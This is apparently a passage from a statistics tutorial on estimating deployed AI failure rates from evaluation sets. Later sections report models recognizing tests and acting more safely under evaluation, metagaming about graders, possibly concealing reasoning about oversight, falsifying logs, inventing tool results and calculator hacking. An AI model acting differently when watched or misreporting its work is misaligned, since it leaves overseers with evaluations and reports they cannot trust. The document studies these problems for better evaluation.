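Strata built from all the covariates removed 71% of the bias for mathematics and 86% for vocabulary. The various ways of using the full propensity score, including weighting and regression, removed about 58% to 96%. Strata built only from sex, age, marital status and ethnicity removed just 17% for mathematics and 30% for vocabulary. Also adjusting for covariates within these strata made the bias for mathematics 5% larger than with no adjustment.

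The reason is that those four characteristics had little to do with the choice. Students who preferred literature to mathematics were much more likely to choose vocabulary training, and they did better on the vocabulary test and worse on the mathematics test. Age and marital status hardly predicted the choice. Shadish and colleagues call such characteristics "predictors of convenience", because researchers often have them anyway. A traffic log has convenient covariates too, such as language, length and date.

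The convenient covariates also passed balance checks after stratification. One check was whether each covariate varied by a similar amount in both groups. All five variables that represented the four characteristics met this standard, but only 16 of the full list of 25 covariates did, down from 17 before adjustment. The adjustment would have looked successful to a researcher who had only the convenient covariates.

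The percentages are imprecise because the biases to be removed were only about one point and had large standard errors. The experiment also estimated differences between treatments, whereas estimating a failure rate requires covariates that predict the level of the outcome. The experiment is therefore mainly useful to testers as a guide to what to measure. If experts wrote evaluation prompts to trick the model, a rough label for trickiness is probably more useful than many precise measurements of length and format.

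### How strong would a hidden feature have to be?

Sensitivity analysis estimates how much a hidden difference, if one exists, could change the result. Zhao and colleagues trace the method to an argument about smoking. In 1958, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, because a genetic predisposition could lead people both to smoke and to develop the disease. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that this predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the figures. Few people thought that likely, which strengthened the case against smoking.

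Rosenbaum and Rubin developed a version for strata in 1983, in a paper reprinted as *Assessing Sensitivity to an Unobserved Binary Covariate in an Observational Study* (Rubin and Rosenbaum, 2006). They applied it to the heart patients. After adjustment with the five strata, 67% of surgical patients and 36% of drug patients had symptom relief after six months, a difference of 31 percentage points. Rosenbaum and Rubin then imagined a hidden yes-or-no characteristic and specified how common it was, how much it changed a patient's odds of having surgery, and how much it changed the odds of improvement under each treatment. For every combination of these values, they recalculated the effect of surgery as if they had measured the characteristic.

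The smallest estimate of the benefit of surgery was 28 points if a hidden characteristic could double the odds of both surgery and improvement, and 25 points if it could triple them. To account for the whole benefit, the characteristic would have to much more than triple both odds in patients already similar on 74 covariates.

VanderWeele and Arah repeat the calculation with their simpler formula, which uses percentages instead of odds. The characteristic could account for all 31 points if it were 60 percentage points more common among surgical patients and raised the chance of relief by about 52 points, since 0.6 × 0.517 = 0.31. They consider this unlikely too, though slightly less so than it seems when expressed in odds.

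An auditor may be able to do better than imagine. *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator* (2016) distinguishes features that nobody has measured anywhere from those that researchers have measured in the study but not in the target population. Hostile prompts could be of the latter kind, because the experts can say which of their prompts they meant as tricks. The auditor then knows both failure rates, 38% and 2%, and lacks only the hostile share of traffic in the top stratum, $u_T$. The overall failure rate becomes

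$$\theta_T\approx 3.0\%+7.2\%\times u_T .$$

The rate is 3.0% if none of that traffic is hostile and 4.4% if 20% of it is. It reaches 6.6% only if hostile prompts are as common in traffic as in the evaluation set. A reader who doubts the auditor's guess about $u_T$ can substitute another.

### Bounds on the weights

An auditor who can't name the hidden feature can instead assume a limit on how wrong the weights are. In the model that Zhao and colleagues use, learning a unit's outcome can multiply or divide its odds of being in the sample by at most a chosen factor. For prompts, the weight is proportional to the inverse of those odds, so each weight could be wrong by up to the same factor.

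*Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) describes an equivalent setup, which Peter Aronow and Donald Lee proposed in 2013. This setup assumes that the largest true weight is at most γ times the smallest. If each weight may be twice or half what it should be, the true weights of two prompts in the same stratum can differ by up to a factor of four, so γ = 4.

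The failure rate is highest when every failure has the largest possible weight and every success the smallest. In the auditor's top stratum, the model failed on 110 prompts and succeeded on 440. Counting each failure twice and each success half gives 220 against 220, a failure rate of 50%. Reversing the weights gives 55 against 880, or 5.9%. Doing this in every stratum gives

$$\sum_j\pi_j\,\frac{p_j}{p_j+\gamma(1-p_j)}\;\le\;\theta_T\;\le\;\sum_j\pi_j\,\frac{\gamma p_j}{\gamma p_j+1-p_j} .$$

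Within each stratum, the odds of failure in real traffic may differ from the odds in the evaluation set by a factor of up to γ. The table shows the result for the auditor's five strata.

| Possible error in the weights, either way | γ | Range for the failure rate in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.6% |
| Factor of 1.25 | 1.56 | 4.5% to 9.5% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.2% to 12.6% |
| Factor of 2 | 4 | 1.9% to 18.9% |
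| Factor of 3 | 9 | 0.8% to 30.0% |

With a factor of two, the 6.6% estimate becomes a range of 1.9% to 18.9%. The true rate in the hostile example, 3.4%, is within this range, but partly by luck. In the top stratum, the true rate of 3.8% is below the stratum's lower limit of 5.9%. The overall range still contains the true overall rate because it also allows for errors in the other strata, which have none in this example.

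The range is wide because it allows for the worst case on every prompt at once. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) tightens such bounds using facts about the population and the known direction of selection. For example, if the auditor is sure that the experts' prompts are at least as hard as traffic in every stratum, hidden differences can only have raised her estimate, and the range becomes 1.9% to 6.6%.

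She can also use each stratum's known share of traffic. If each prompt's true weight is between half and twice the stratum's average weight, the failure rate in a stratum can at most halve or double, which gives a range of 3.3% to 13.2%. The wider range applies if she limits only the ratio between two prompts' weights. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) departs further from the worst case by limiting how much of the variation in the true weights the estimated weights fail to capture, instead of limiting the error for each unit. Miratrix and colleagues narrow bounds on average test scores by assuming that the scores have a symmetric distribution, but this doesn't help when each outcome is either a failure or a success.

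The bounds treat the observed failure rates as exact, so the lowest stratum, where the model got 20 out of 20 right, contributes zero to both limits. If its failure rate in the evaluation set were 5%, it could raise the upper limit by as much as 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues account for sampling error by resampling the data many times, finding the lowest and highest possible estimates each time, and reporting a range that covers nearly all of them. As with the auditor's original estimate, resampling doesn't help with the lowest stratum. The bounds also can't account for a hidden kind of prompt that never appears in the evaluation set, because weighting only changes how much the included prompts count.

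### Choosing the factor

The auditor can't determine the right factor from the evaluation data. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) notes that researchers who use this kind of method have to estimate a worst-case limit themselves. One approach is to start from the release decision and check how large an error would change it. If the assistant may be released only with a failure rate below 10%, the auditor's result still supports release with errors of a factor of 1.25, but not of 1.5. People who disagree about hidden differences can then debate whether a factor of 1.5 is plausible.

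Measured covariates can serve as a benchmark for how strong a hidden one would have to be to change an estimate. Imbens (2003), in *Sensitivity to Exogeneity Assumptions in Program Evaluation*, asked how strongly a hidden characteristic would have to predict both participation in a job-training programme and later earnings to change the programme's estimated benefit by $1,000. In a randomized comparison, it would have to be far stronger than people's whole recorded earnings history. When the comparison group came from a general survey, a characteristic much weaker than the previous year's earnings would have been enough. Limiting both groups to people with low past earnings made them more alike and the estimate more robust.

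The auditor can make a similar comparison with language. Before adjustment, non-English prompts made up 30% of traffic but 16% of the evaluation set. Their weight was therefore 0.30/0.16 = 1.88, and the weight for English prompts was 0.70/0.84 = 0.83. The ratio of the two weights is 2.25, or a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If a hidden feature is as unbalanced within each stratum as language was overall, the failure rate could be anywhere from 3.2% to 12.6%.

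A hidden feature may be much more unbalanced than anything the auditor has measured. In the top stratum, hostile prompts need a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and the others need 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, a ratio of 19. Using that ratio in every stratum would give a range from 0.4% to 42%, which is too wide to be useful. The auditor should ask how the evaluation prompts were chosen. If people picked them to make the model fail, a comparison with language is too optimistic.

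In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) compared measured and hidden differences using 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, they predicted one site's result from the other's, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology. When they assumed no hidden difference, their prediction intervals contained the actual result less often than they should have. Worst-case bounds contained it often enough but were very wide.

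They also found that, on a suitable standardized scale, the hidden differences were often smaller than the measured ones. Intervals that used the measured difference as a limit on the hidden one were reliable and much shorter than the worst-case bounds. This supports using measured covariates as a guide, although the standardized scale differs from that of the factor γ.

The finding may not carry over to most safety evaluations. Jin and colleagues limit it to settings where researchers tried to keep the studies alike and differences arose from many small accidents. They warn that it may not apply when the recruitment strategy changes, for instance from university students to middle-aged people. An evaluation set written by experts who want the model to fail is a large change of this type. The finding is more relevant to an auditor who uses last year's traffic to estimate this year's failure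 rate, if nothing important about the product has changed.

### What a small sample of traffic adds

If the auditor already suspects hostile prompts, she can replace much of this guesswork by reading 200 prompts from the top stratum of traffic and counting the hostile ones, without running the model. If she finds 10, the hostile share is probably between 2.7% and 9.0%. Her formula then gives an overall failure rate between 3.2% and 3.6%, ignoring uncertainty in the failure rates it uses. This works only if hostility is the only hidden difference.

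Grading answers to real traffic prompts protects the auditor against hidden differences she hasn't thought of. Reference answers for all 5,000 traffic prompts would cost too much, but experts could write them for 100 prompts drawn at random from the top stratum. If the true failure rate there is 3.8%, they will find about four failures. If it were 20%, as in the evaluation set, the chance of finding four or fewer would be less than one in 100,000. The auditor would therefore know that the 20% was wrong for traffic in this stratum, and replacing it with the observed 4% would lower her overall estimate to 3.4%.

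The top stratum is a better source for the 100 prompts than traffic as a whole, because it contributes most to the auditor's estimate and accounts for just over half the width of the range from 1.9% to 18.9%. In a random sample of 100 prompts from all traffic, she would expect about seven failures if her estimate of 6.6% were right and three if the true rate were 3.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

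The graded sample also shows that a factor of two was too small for the top stratum. Failure rates of 20% and 4% correspond to odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 24, so hidden differences there amount to γ = 6, or about 2.4 either way. The auditor no longer needs a factor for that stratum, because the graded prompts came from traffic, and a 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. If she keeps a factor of two for the other four strata, the overall range is 1.0% to 10.8%. If she assumes their hidden differences could be as large as those in the top stratum, the range is 0.8% to 14.1%, and the next prompts to grade should come from the fourth stratum, which now contributes the most uncertainty.

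## When a model answers differently because it is being tested

The 100 prompts the auditor drew from the top stratum of traffic protect her against hidden differences between prompts, but she still has to run the model on them in a test. If the model recognizes the test and answers more carefully, it will fail less often than it does when users send the same prompts, and her corrected estimate will be too low.

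### Two failure rates for one prompt

As before, the evaluation prompts in stratum j have failure rate $p_j$ under test, and the traffic prompts have failure rate $p_j^T$ in use. Now let $p_j^{*}$ be the failure rate that those same traffic prompts would have if the tester ran them in the evaluation. The error in the stratum is then

$$p_j-p_j^T=\underbrace{(p_j-p_j^{*})}_{\text{different prompts}}+\underbrace{(p_j^{*}-p_j^T)}_{\text{effect of testing}} .$$

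Good covariates and fine strata can bring the part of the error due to different prompts close to zero. Balancing the prompts can't reduce the effect of testing, because that effect is a difference in how the model answers the same prompts when it is tested and when it is deployed. It would remain even if the evaluation set were a random sample of traffic. It violates the assumption of identical conditions, not independence or overlap.

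For example, suppose a model fails on 2% of the prompts it classifies as tests and 10% of the rest, and that it classifies 90% of prompts as tests in the evaluation but only 5% in real use. Its failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8% in the evaluation and 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6% in use. The evaluation therefore underestimates the failure rate in use by 6.8 points. This bias has the same form as the bias from a hidden feature, (0.90 − 0.05) × (2% − 10%) = −6.8 points. But the tester can't stratify on whether the model classifies a prompt as a test, because that happens while the model is working out its answer.

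The bounds from the previous section may not help either. They reweight the failures the tester observed, so if a model never fails under test, the upper limit on its estimated failure rate is zero no matter how large a factor the tester allows.

### Cues in the wording and cues in the setting

Some cues that a model is being tested are in the prompt itself, such as lettered answer options, and the tester can record these as covariates. If some evaluation prompts lack a cue, the tester can reweight them to represent the traffic that lacks it. But if every evaluation prompt has the cue and hardly any traffic does, the overlap assumption fails, because there are no evaluation prompts without the cue to reweight.

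Other cues come from the setting, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), simulated tools or an implausibly tidy folder of files. Stratifying on the user's prompts does not adjust for these. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a particular marker in its output when it appears to be under evaluation. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also evaluate a deployed model.

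Removing every such cue is hard. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) took the first user message from each of 50 real transcripts, re-created the rest of the task in an automated audit, and compared the result with the original. Repeated critique and revision made the re-creations more realistic for all four models tested, but the originals were still noticeably more realistic.

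Such cues can matter even when a model isn't strategic. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has overfitted to the regularities of tests from one that uses those regularities to pursue different aims in different contexts. The two can behave identically throughout an evaluation, and either makes the measured failure rate wrong.

### How recognizable ordinary evaluations are

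Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model. The replayed traffic consists of real conversations in which GPT-5.2 wrote a new final response.

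| Source of transcripts | Detector says "evaluation" | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
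| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

(Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer doesn't want, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.)

The detector recognized nearly every transcript from every evaluation, but the rate of written mentions varied widely. The 26.8% rate for scheming comes almost entirely from one large test about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the rate was 44%. Eight of the other 14 scheming tests had no mentions.

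The detector works like an estimated propensity score, because it predicts from a transcript's contents whether the transcript belongs to the evaluation set. However, it gives a yes or no instead of a probability, and it also uses the model's response, which a proper covariate can't depend on. Out of about 10,000 transcripts from scheming tests, it classified roughly one as real traffic, so there is very little overlap. A stratum of the transcripts it classifies as real traffic would contain that one test transcript and nearly 95% of real traffic.

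The detector relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. A tester can safely treat these like the line breaks in the auditor's web form, and leave them out of the score, only if the model under test doesn't answer differently when a question looks like an exam.

### Reasoning about graders and oversight

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced this kind of reasoning in o3, an earlier OpenAI model, through a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded capability and came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming also increased in a test where the reasoning stayed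 about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour. A model may correctly recognize that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obedience. So a tester can't assume that evaluation awareness always lowers the measured failure rate.

A model's written reasoning may also stop showing what drives its behaviour. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

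### Recognition that nobody can read

Researchers have therefore looked inside models for signs that they recognize a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained system that translates a model's internal activity into text. The researchers applied it to 50 points in each response by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness by this measure. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

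The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The method's percentages are useful only for comparison, because nobody can observe what the model recognized. On a test involving blackmail, the method even found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing.

Internal and written signs of test awareness also fail to match in smaller models. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance. But a prompt's internal score was at most weakly correlated with whether the model mentioned a test, with a rank correlation no higher than 0.19 in absolute value. A judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses.

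Removing mentions of testing from a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two coding models to use type hints, which are optional Python annotations, more often in tests than in real use. Resampling the main model's reasoning removed every detected mention of testing but left a gap of 7.0 percentage points between test and real use. The same method left a gap of 65.3 points in the smaller model. A tester who discards transcripts that mention a test therefore can't assume that the rest show normal behaviour.

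A model may detect a test without changing its answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently in it. The detector's 99% for GPT-5.2 shows that the transcripts contain enough information to identify a test. It does not measure how many of those prompts GPT-5.2 would have answered differently in real use.

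### Making test prompts look real

Researchers can look for an effect on behaviour by making the prompts more realistic and seeing what changes. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) started with 371 role-playing scenarios, many of which give the model's character a reason to lie. To estimate how much each prompt resembled real use, they scored it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote seven versions of each prompt in a more conversational style, and they kept the version with the highest score, or the original if none scored higher.

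The share of prompts the probe classified as resembling real use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. Random changes to the sentences raised it only to 15.1%. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. The drop in deception ranged from 39 points for Llama 3.3 to a statistically insignificant 3 points for the smallest model, GPT-OSS-20B. Taken at face value, these results mean the original test made the models look less honest than they would be in real use.

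But the rewriting often changed the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and the manager asks what happened. In the rewritten version, a user describes the same situation and asks what to tell the manager. Claude 4.1 Opus invented an excuse when playing the employee and advised honesty when the user asked for help. A model may lie in character and still give honest advice, so this change doesn't show that it had recognized a test. The experiment compares two different prompts, whereas the effect of testing is the difference between answers to the same prompt in two settings.

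The rewriting also had limited success by the study's own measure, since the probe still classified almost three quarters of the prompts as test-like. Xiong and colleagues chose the versions using Llama's internal activity, which may partly explain the large change in Llama's answers.

### How much behaviour changes

More direct evidence comes from changing a model's internal activity without changing the prompt. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes such an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When internal features associated with fake or suspicious content were suppressed, the model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more. This suggests the tests had made it look safer than it was.

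*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) shows why such results may exaggerate the effect of awareness. The researchers identified neurons in the open model QwQ-32B whose activity differed most between sentences of reasoning that mentioned a test and other sentences. They then fixed those neurons at their usual activity level in the other sentences. On harmful requests for which the model's reasoning mentioned no test with or without the intervention, fixing 30,000 of these neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing 30,000 random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

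They then split the fall in refusals across the whole set of requests into three parts. Losing the written mentions of a test explained only 4–10%, too little to distinguish from zero. About half occurred because the intervention also disrupted the neurons' direct contribution to refusing. The remaining 39–47% is an upper limit on the effect of unwritten awareness, because it includes any other internal changes. So a tester who suppresses these neurons to imitate real use may get a model that refuses less often than the deployed model does.

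The direction of the effect can depend on what the model takes the test to measure. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sorted Qwen3-32B's reasoning by whether it described a test of ability or a test of safety. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described a test of ability. Because prompts that invite one interpretation may also differ in other ways, Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences describing one kind of test or the other into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 insertions shifted compliance in the expected direction.

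Evaluation awareness can also distort comparisons between models. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often one open model mentioned being tested. If recognizing tests makes the newer version refuse harmful requests more often, it could appear safer than its predecessor without being any safer in use.

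These effects were measured on particular models, mostly small open ones, and in tests of harmful requests, so the auditor can't simply subtract them from her own estimate. She can measure the effect of a known cue by running the same prompts with and without it. Suppose the model fails on 30 of 1,000 prompts only when the cue is absent and on 10 only when it is present. The cue then lowers the failure rate by 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 3.2. To apply this result to real traffic, she would need to weight the prompts by stratum. The comparison also misses the effect of any cue that both versions share. If the model detects a test in both, the measured effect could be zero even though the model behaves differently in real use.

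## Replaying real conversations and checking forecasts after release

A developer can check an entire estimate, including any effect of testing, by grading the model's real responses after release. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI to test Deployment Simulation, a method in which a new model answers messages from real conversations with an older one. Replay is the main alternative to reweighting an evaluation set. The prompts already come from real traffic, so the tester needs no covariates, scores or strata. Comparing such estimates with real use after release is also the best available way to measure their error.

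### How Deployment Simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, under conditions as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
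4. Fix a grader for each kind of failure and measure the share of responses that fail. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results.

Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the failure rate when model X answers messages from model Y's traffic, and $r(X)$ be X's failure rate in its own traffic. There was no GPT-5.3 Thinking model, so the forecast of GPT-5.4's failure rate, $r(5.4)$, was $r(5.4\to5.2)$.

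Each replay produces a single response from the new model. The older model wrote the earlier replies, and the new model might have taken the conversation in a different direction. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out conversations by OpenAI employees and all use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as well as the business, API and other traffic mentioned earlier. GPT-5 graded the responses for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing tool results and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

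### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Most of these failures are rare, so the researchers measured errors as ratios. If the forecast is f and the true rate is r, the error is

$$\max\left(\frac{f}{r},\frac{r}{f}\right).$$

A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 responses when the true figure is 20 is a twofold error, and so is the reverse. Each rate was estimated from K failures in N responses as $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$ to avoid dividing by zero.

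According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across its forecasts was 1.5-fold. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04-fold |
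| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | None |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6-fold |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7-fold |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5-fold |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0-fold |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21-fold |

The forecast for tool results was the most accurate. The failure rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was far below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate more than tripled.

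Fifteen of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of two. The other five were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

A much cheaper forecast is that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, this also had a median error of about 1.5-fold, and its worst error was only about fivefold. To compare the two methods formally, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast f with the loss

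$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log f+(N-K)\log(1-f)\Big],$$

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed number of failures less surprising. Replay had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average loss was slightly higher. The test therefore gave no support to the hypothesis that replay is better overall (p = 0.66).

Replay's higher average loss isn't strong evidence that replay is useless, because a few common failures dominate the average. A twofold miss adds about 100 times as much to the average loss when the true rate is 200 per 100,000 as when it is 2 per 100,000. Leaving out fabricated facts would have given replay the lower average loss, while leaving out the tool results would have put it much further behind.

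Replay beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 failure rates that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. Splitting the rates this way favours replay in the first group, because the no-change forecast is wrong by at least 1.5-fold for every rate in it. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change that much.

### Which forecasts came before release

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests in early March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

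After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. One was in the estimates from Challenging Prompts, a test described below that served as a second baseline. The other was in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the mistakes made both baselines stronger.

| Forecasts | Replay better than no change | p | Replay better than Challenging Prompts | p |
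|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The forecasts that the team made entirely before release did not significantly beat either baseline. The April revision was still a fair test because the team made it before seeing any outcomes, which is also when Rubin lets investigators revise their strata. The team made the final corrections after seeing outcomes, and Williams and colleagues say that the last p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation.

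More realism did not improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at release, estimated that 99.9534% of responses would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. The revised forecast was 36.5, further from the 63.4 that the graders later found.

### What a test built from past failures can predict

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. They are an extreme case of the problem discussed earlier, selecting an evaluation set by outcome. Williams and colleagues report GPT-5.4's failure rates both on this test and in production, so readers can see how large the distortion is.

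| Kind of failure | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in production | Test rate divided by production rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
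| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single correction factor works for every category. Dividing every test rate by 330 would give the right answer for harassment, but the estimate would be almost four times too high for violence and more than five times too low for sexual content. No factor could correct the last two rows, because GPT-5.4 passed the test every time and still failed in production.

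The ratios are large partly because the harassment test contains only prompts that might lead to harassment, whereas the production rate counts all responses. A covariate for topic could correct for this difference. If 1% of traffic concerned such topics, the estimate would be 1% of 21%, or 210 per 100,000, which is still more than three times too high. The remaining gap would come from choosing prompts that earlier models had failed on, which stratifying by topic can't correct.

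Williams and colleagues instead calibrated the test against past releases. If x is a model's failure rate on the test and q its rate in production, they assumed that

$$\log q=\alpha\log x+\beta$$

and estimated α and β separately for each kind of failure from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For harassment, the published rates give a slope α of about 0.43, so doubling the test rate raises the predicted production rate by about 35%. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 47.6 per 100,000, closer to the truth than replay's 36.5.

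A line fitted to only three earlier models can easily mislead. For sexual content, the model with the lowest failure rate on the test happened to have the highest rate in production, so the slope is about −1. GPT-5.4 did worse on the test than GPT-5.2, so the line predicted it would do better in production. The forecast was 53.9, about half the true rate. For extremism, all three earlier models passed every prompt, which left almost nothing to fit. The forecast was 0.1, and the true rate was 4.6.

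A test like this might still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one. Across the three releases, 13 disallowed-content rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, only four of them in the GPT-5.4 release. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Three of the six that Challenging Prompts missed were for extremism, where it recorded no failures for any model and so predicted no change. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right on 8 and Challenging Prompts on 9, so neither did much better than chance.

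Scores on the test also change over time for reasons other than the model's release. In March, OpenAI reported a 7.7% failure rate for GPT-5.2 in the non-violent wrongdoing category. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported 0.7% for the same model. OpenAI notes that it scores the latest version of each older model and that the evaluations vary somewhat. A line fitted to the March scores could give a very different forecast if the tester applied it to the April scores.

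Adversarial tests can disagree with real use in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports a test on simulated conversations in which unsafe responses about self-harm rose from 3.3% for the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% for the new one. OpenAI saw no increase when it tried the new model online, and said it would investigate the difference.

### Separating the prompt mix from the environment

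A replay forecast can be wrong because users send different prompts to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. In their notation, the ratio of forecast to outcome splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{prompt mix}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}} .$$

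The first factor compares the same model on two sets of prompts in the same test. The second compares the same model in the test and in real use, on prompts from the same traffic, so this factor should equal 1 apart from sampling noise.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the live product exactly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least about 8 (21/2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. Evaluation awareness is a less likely cause, because its measured rates were similar in replayed and real conversations.

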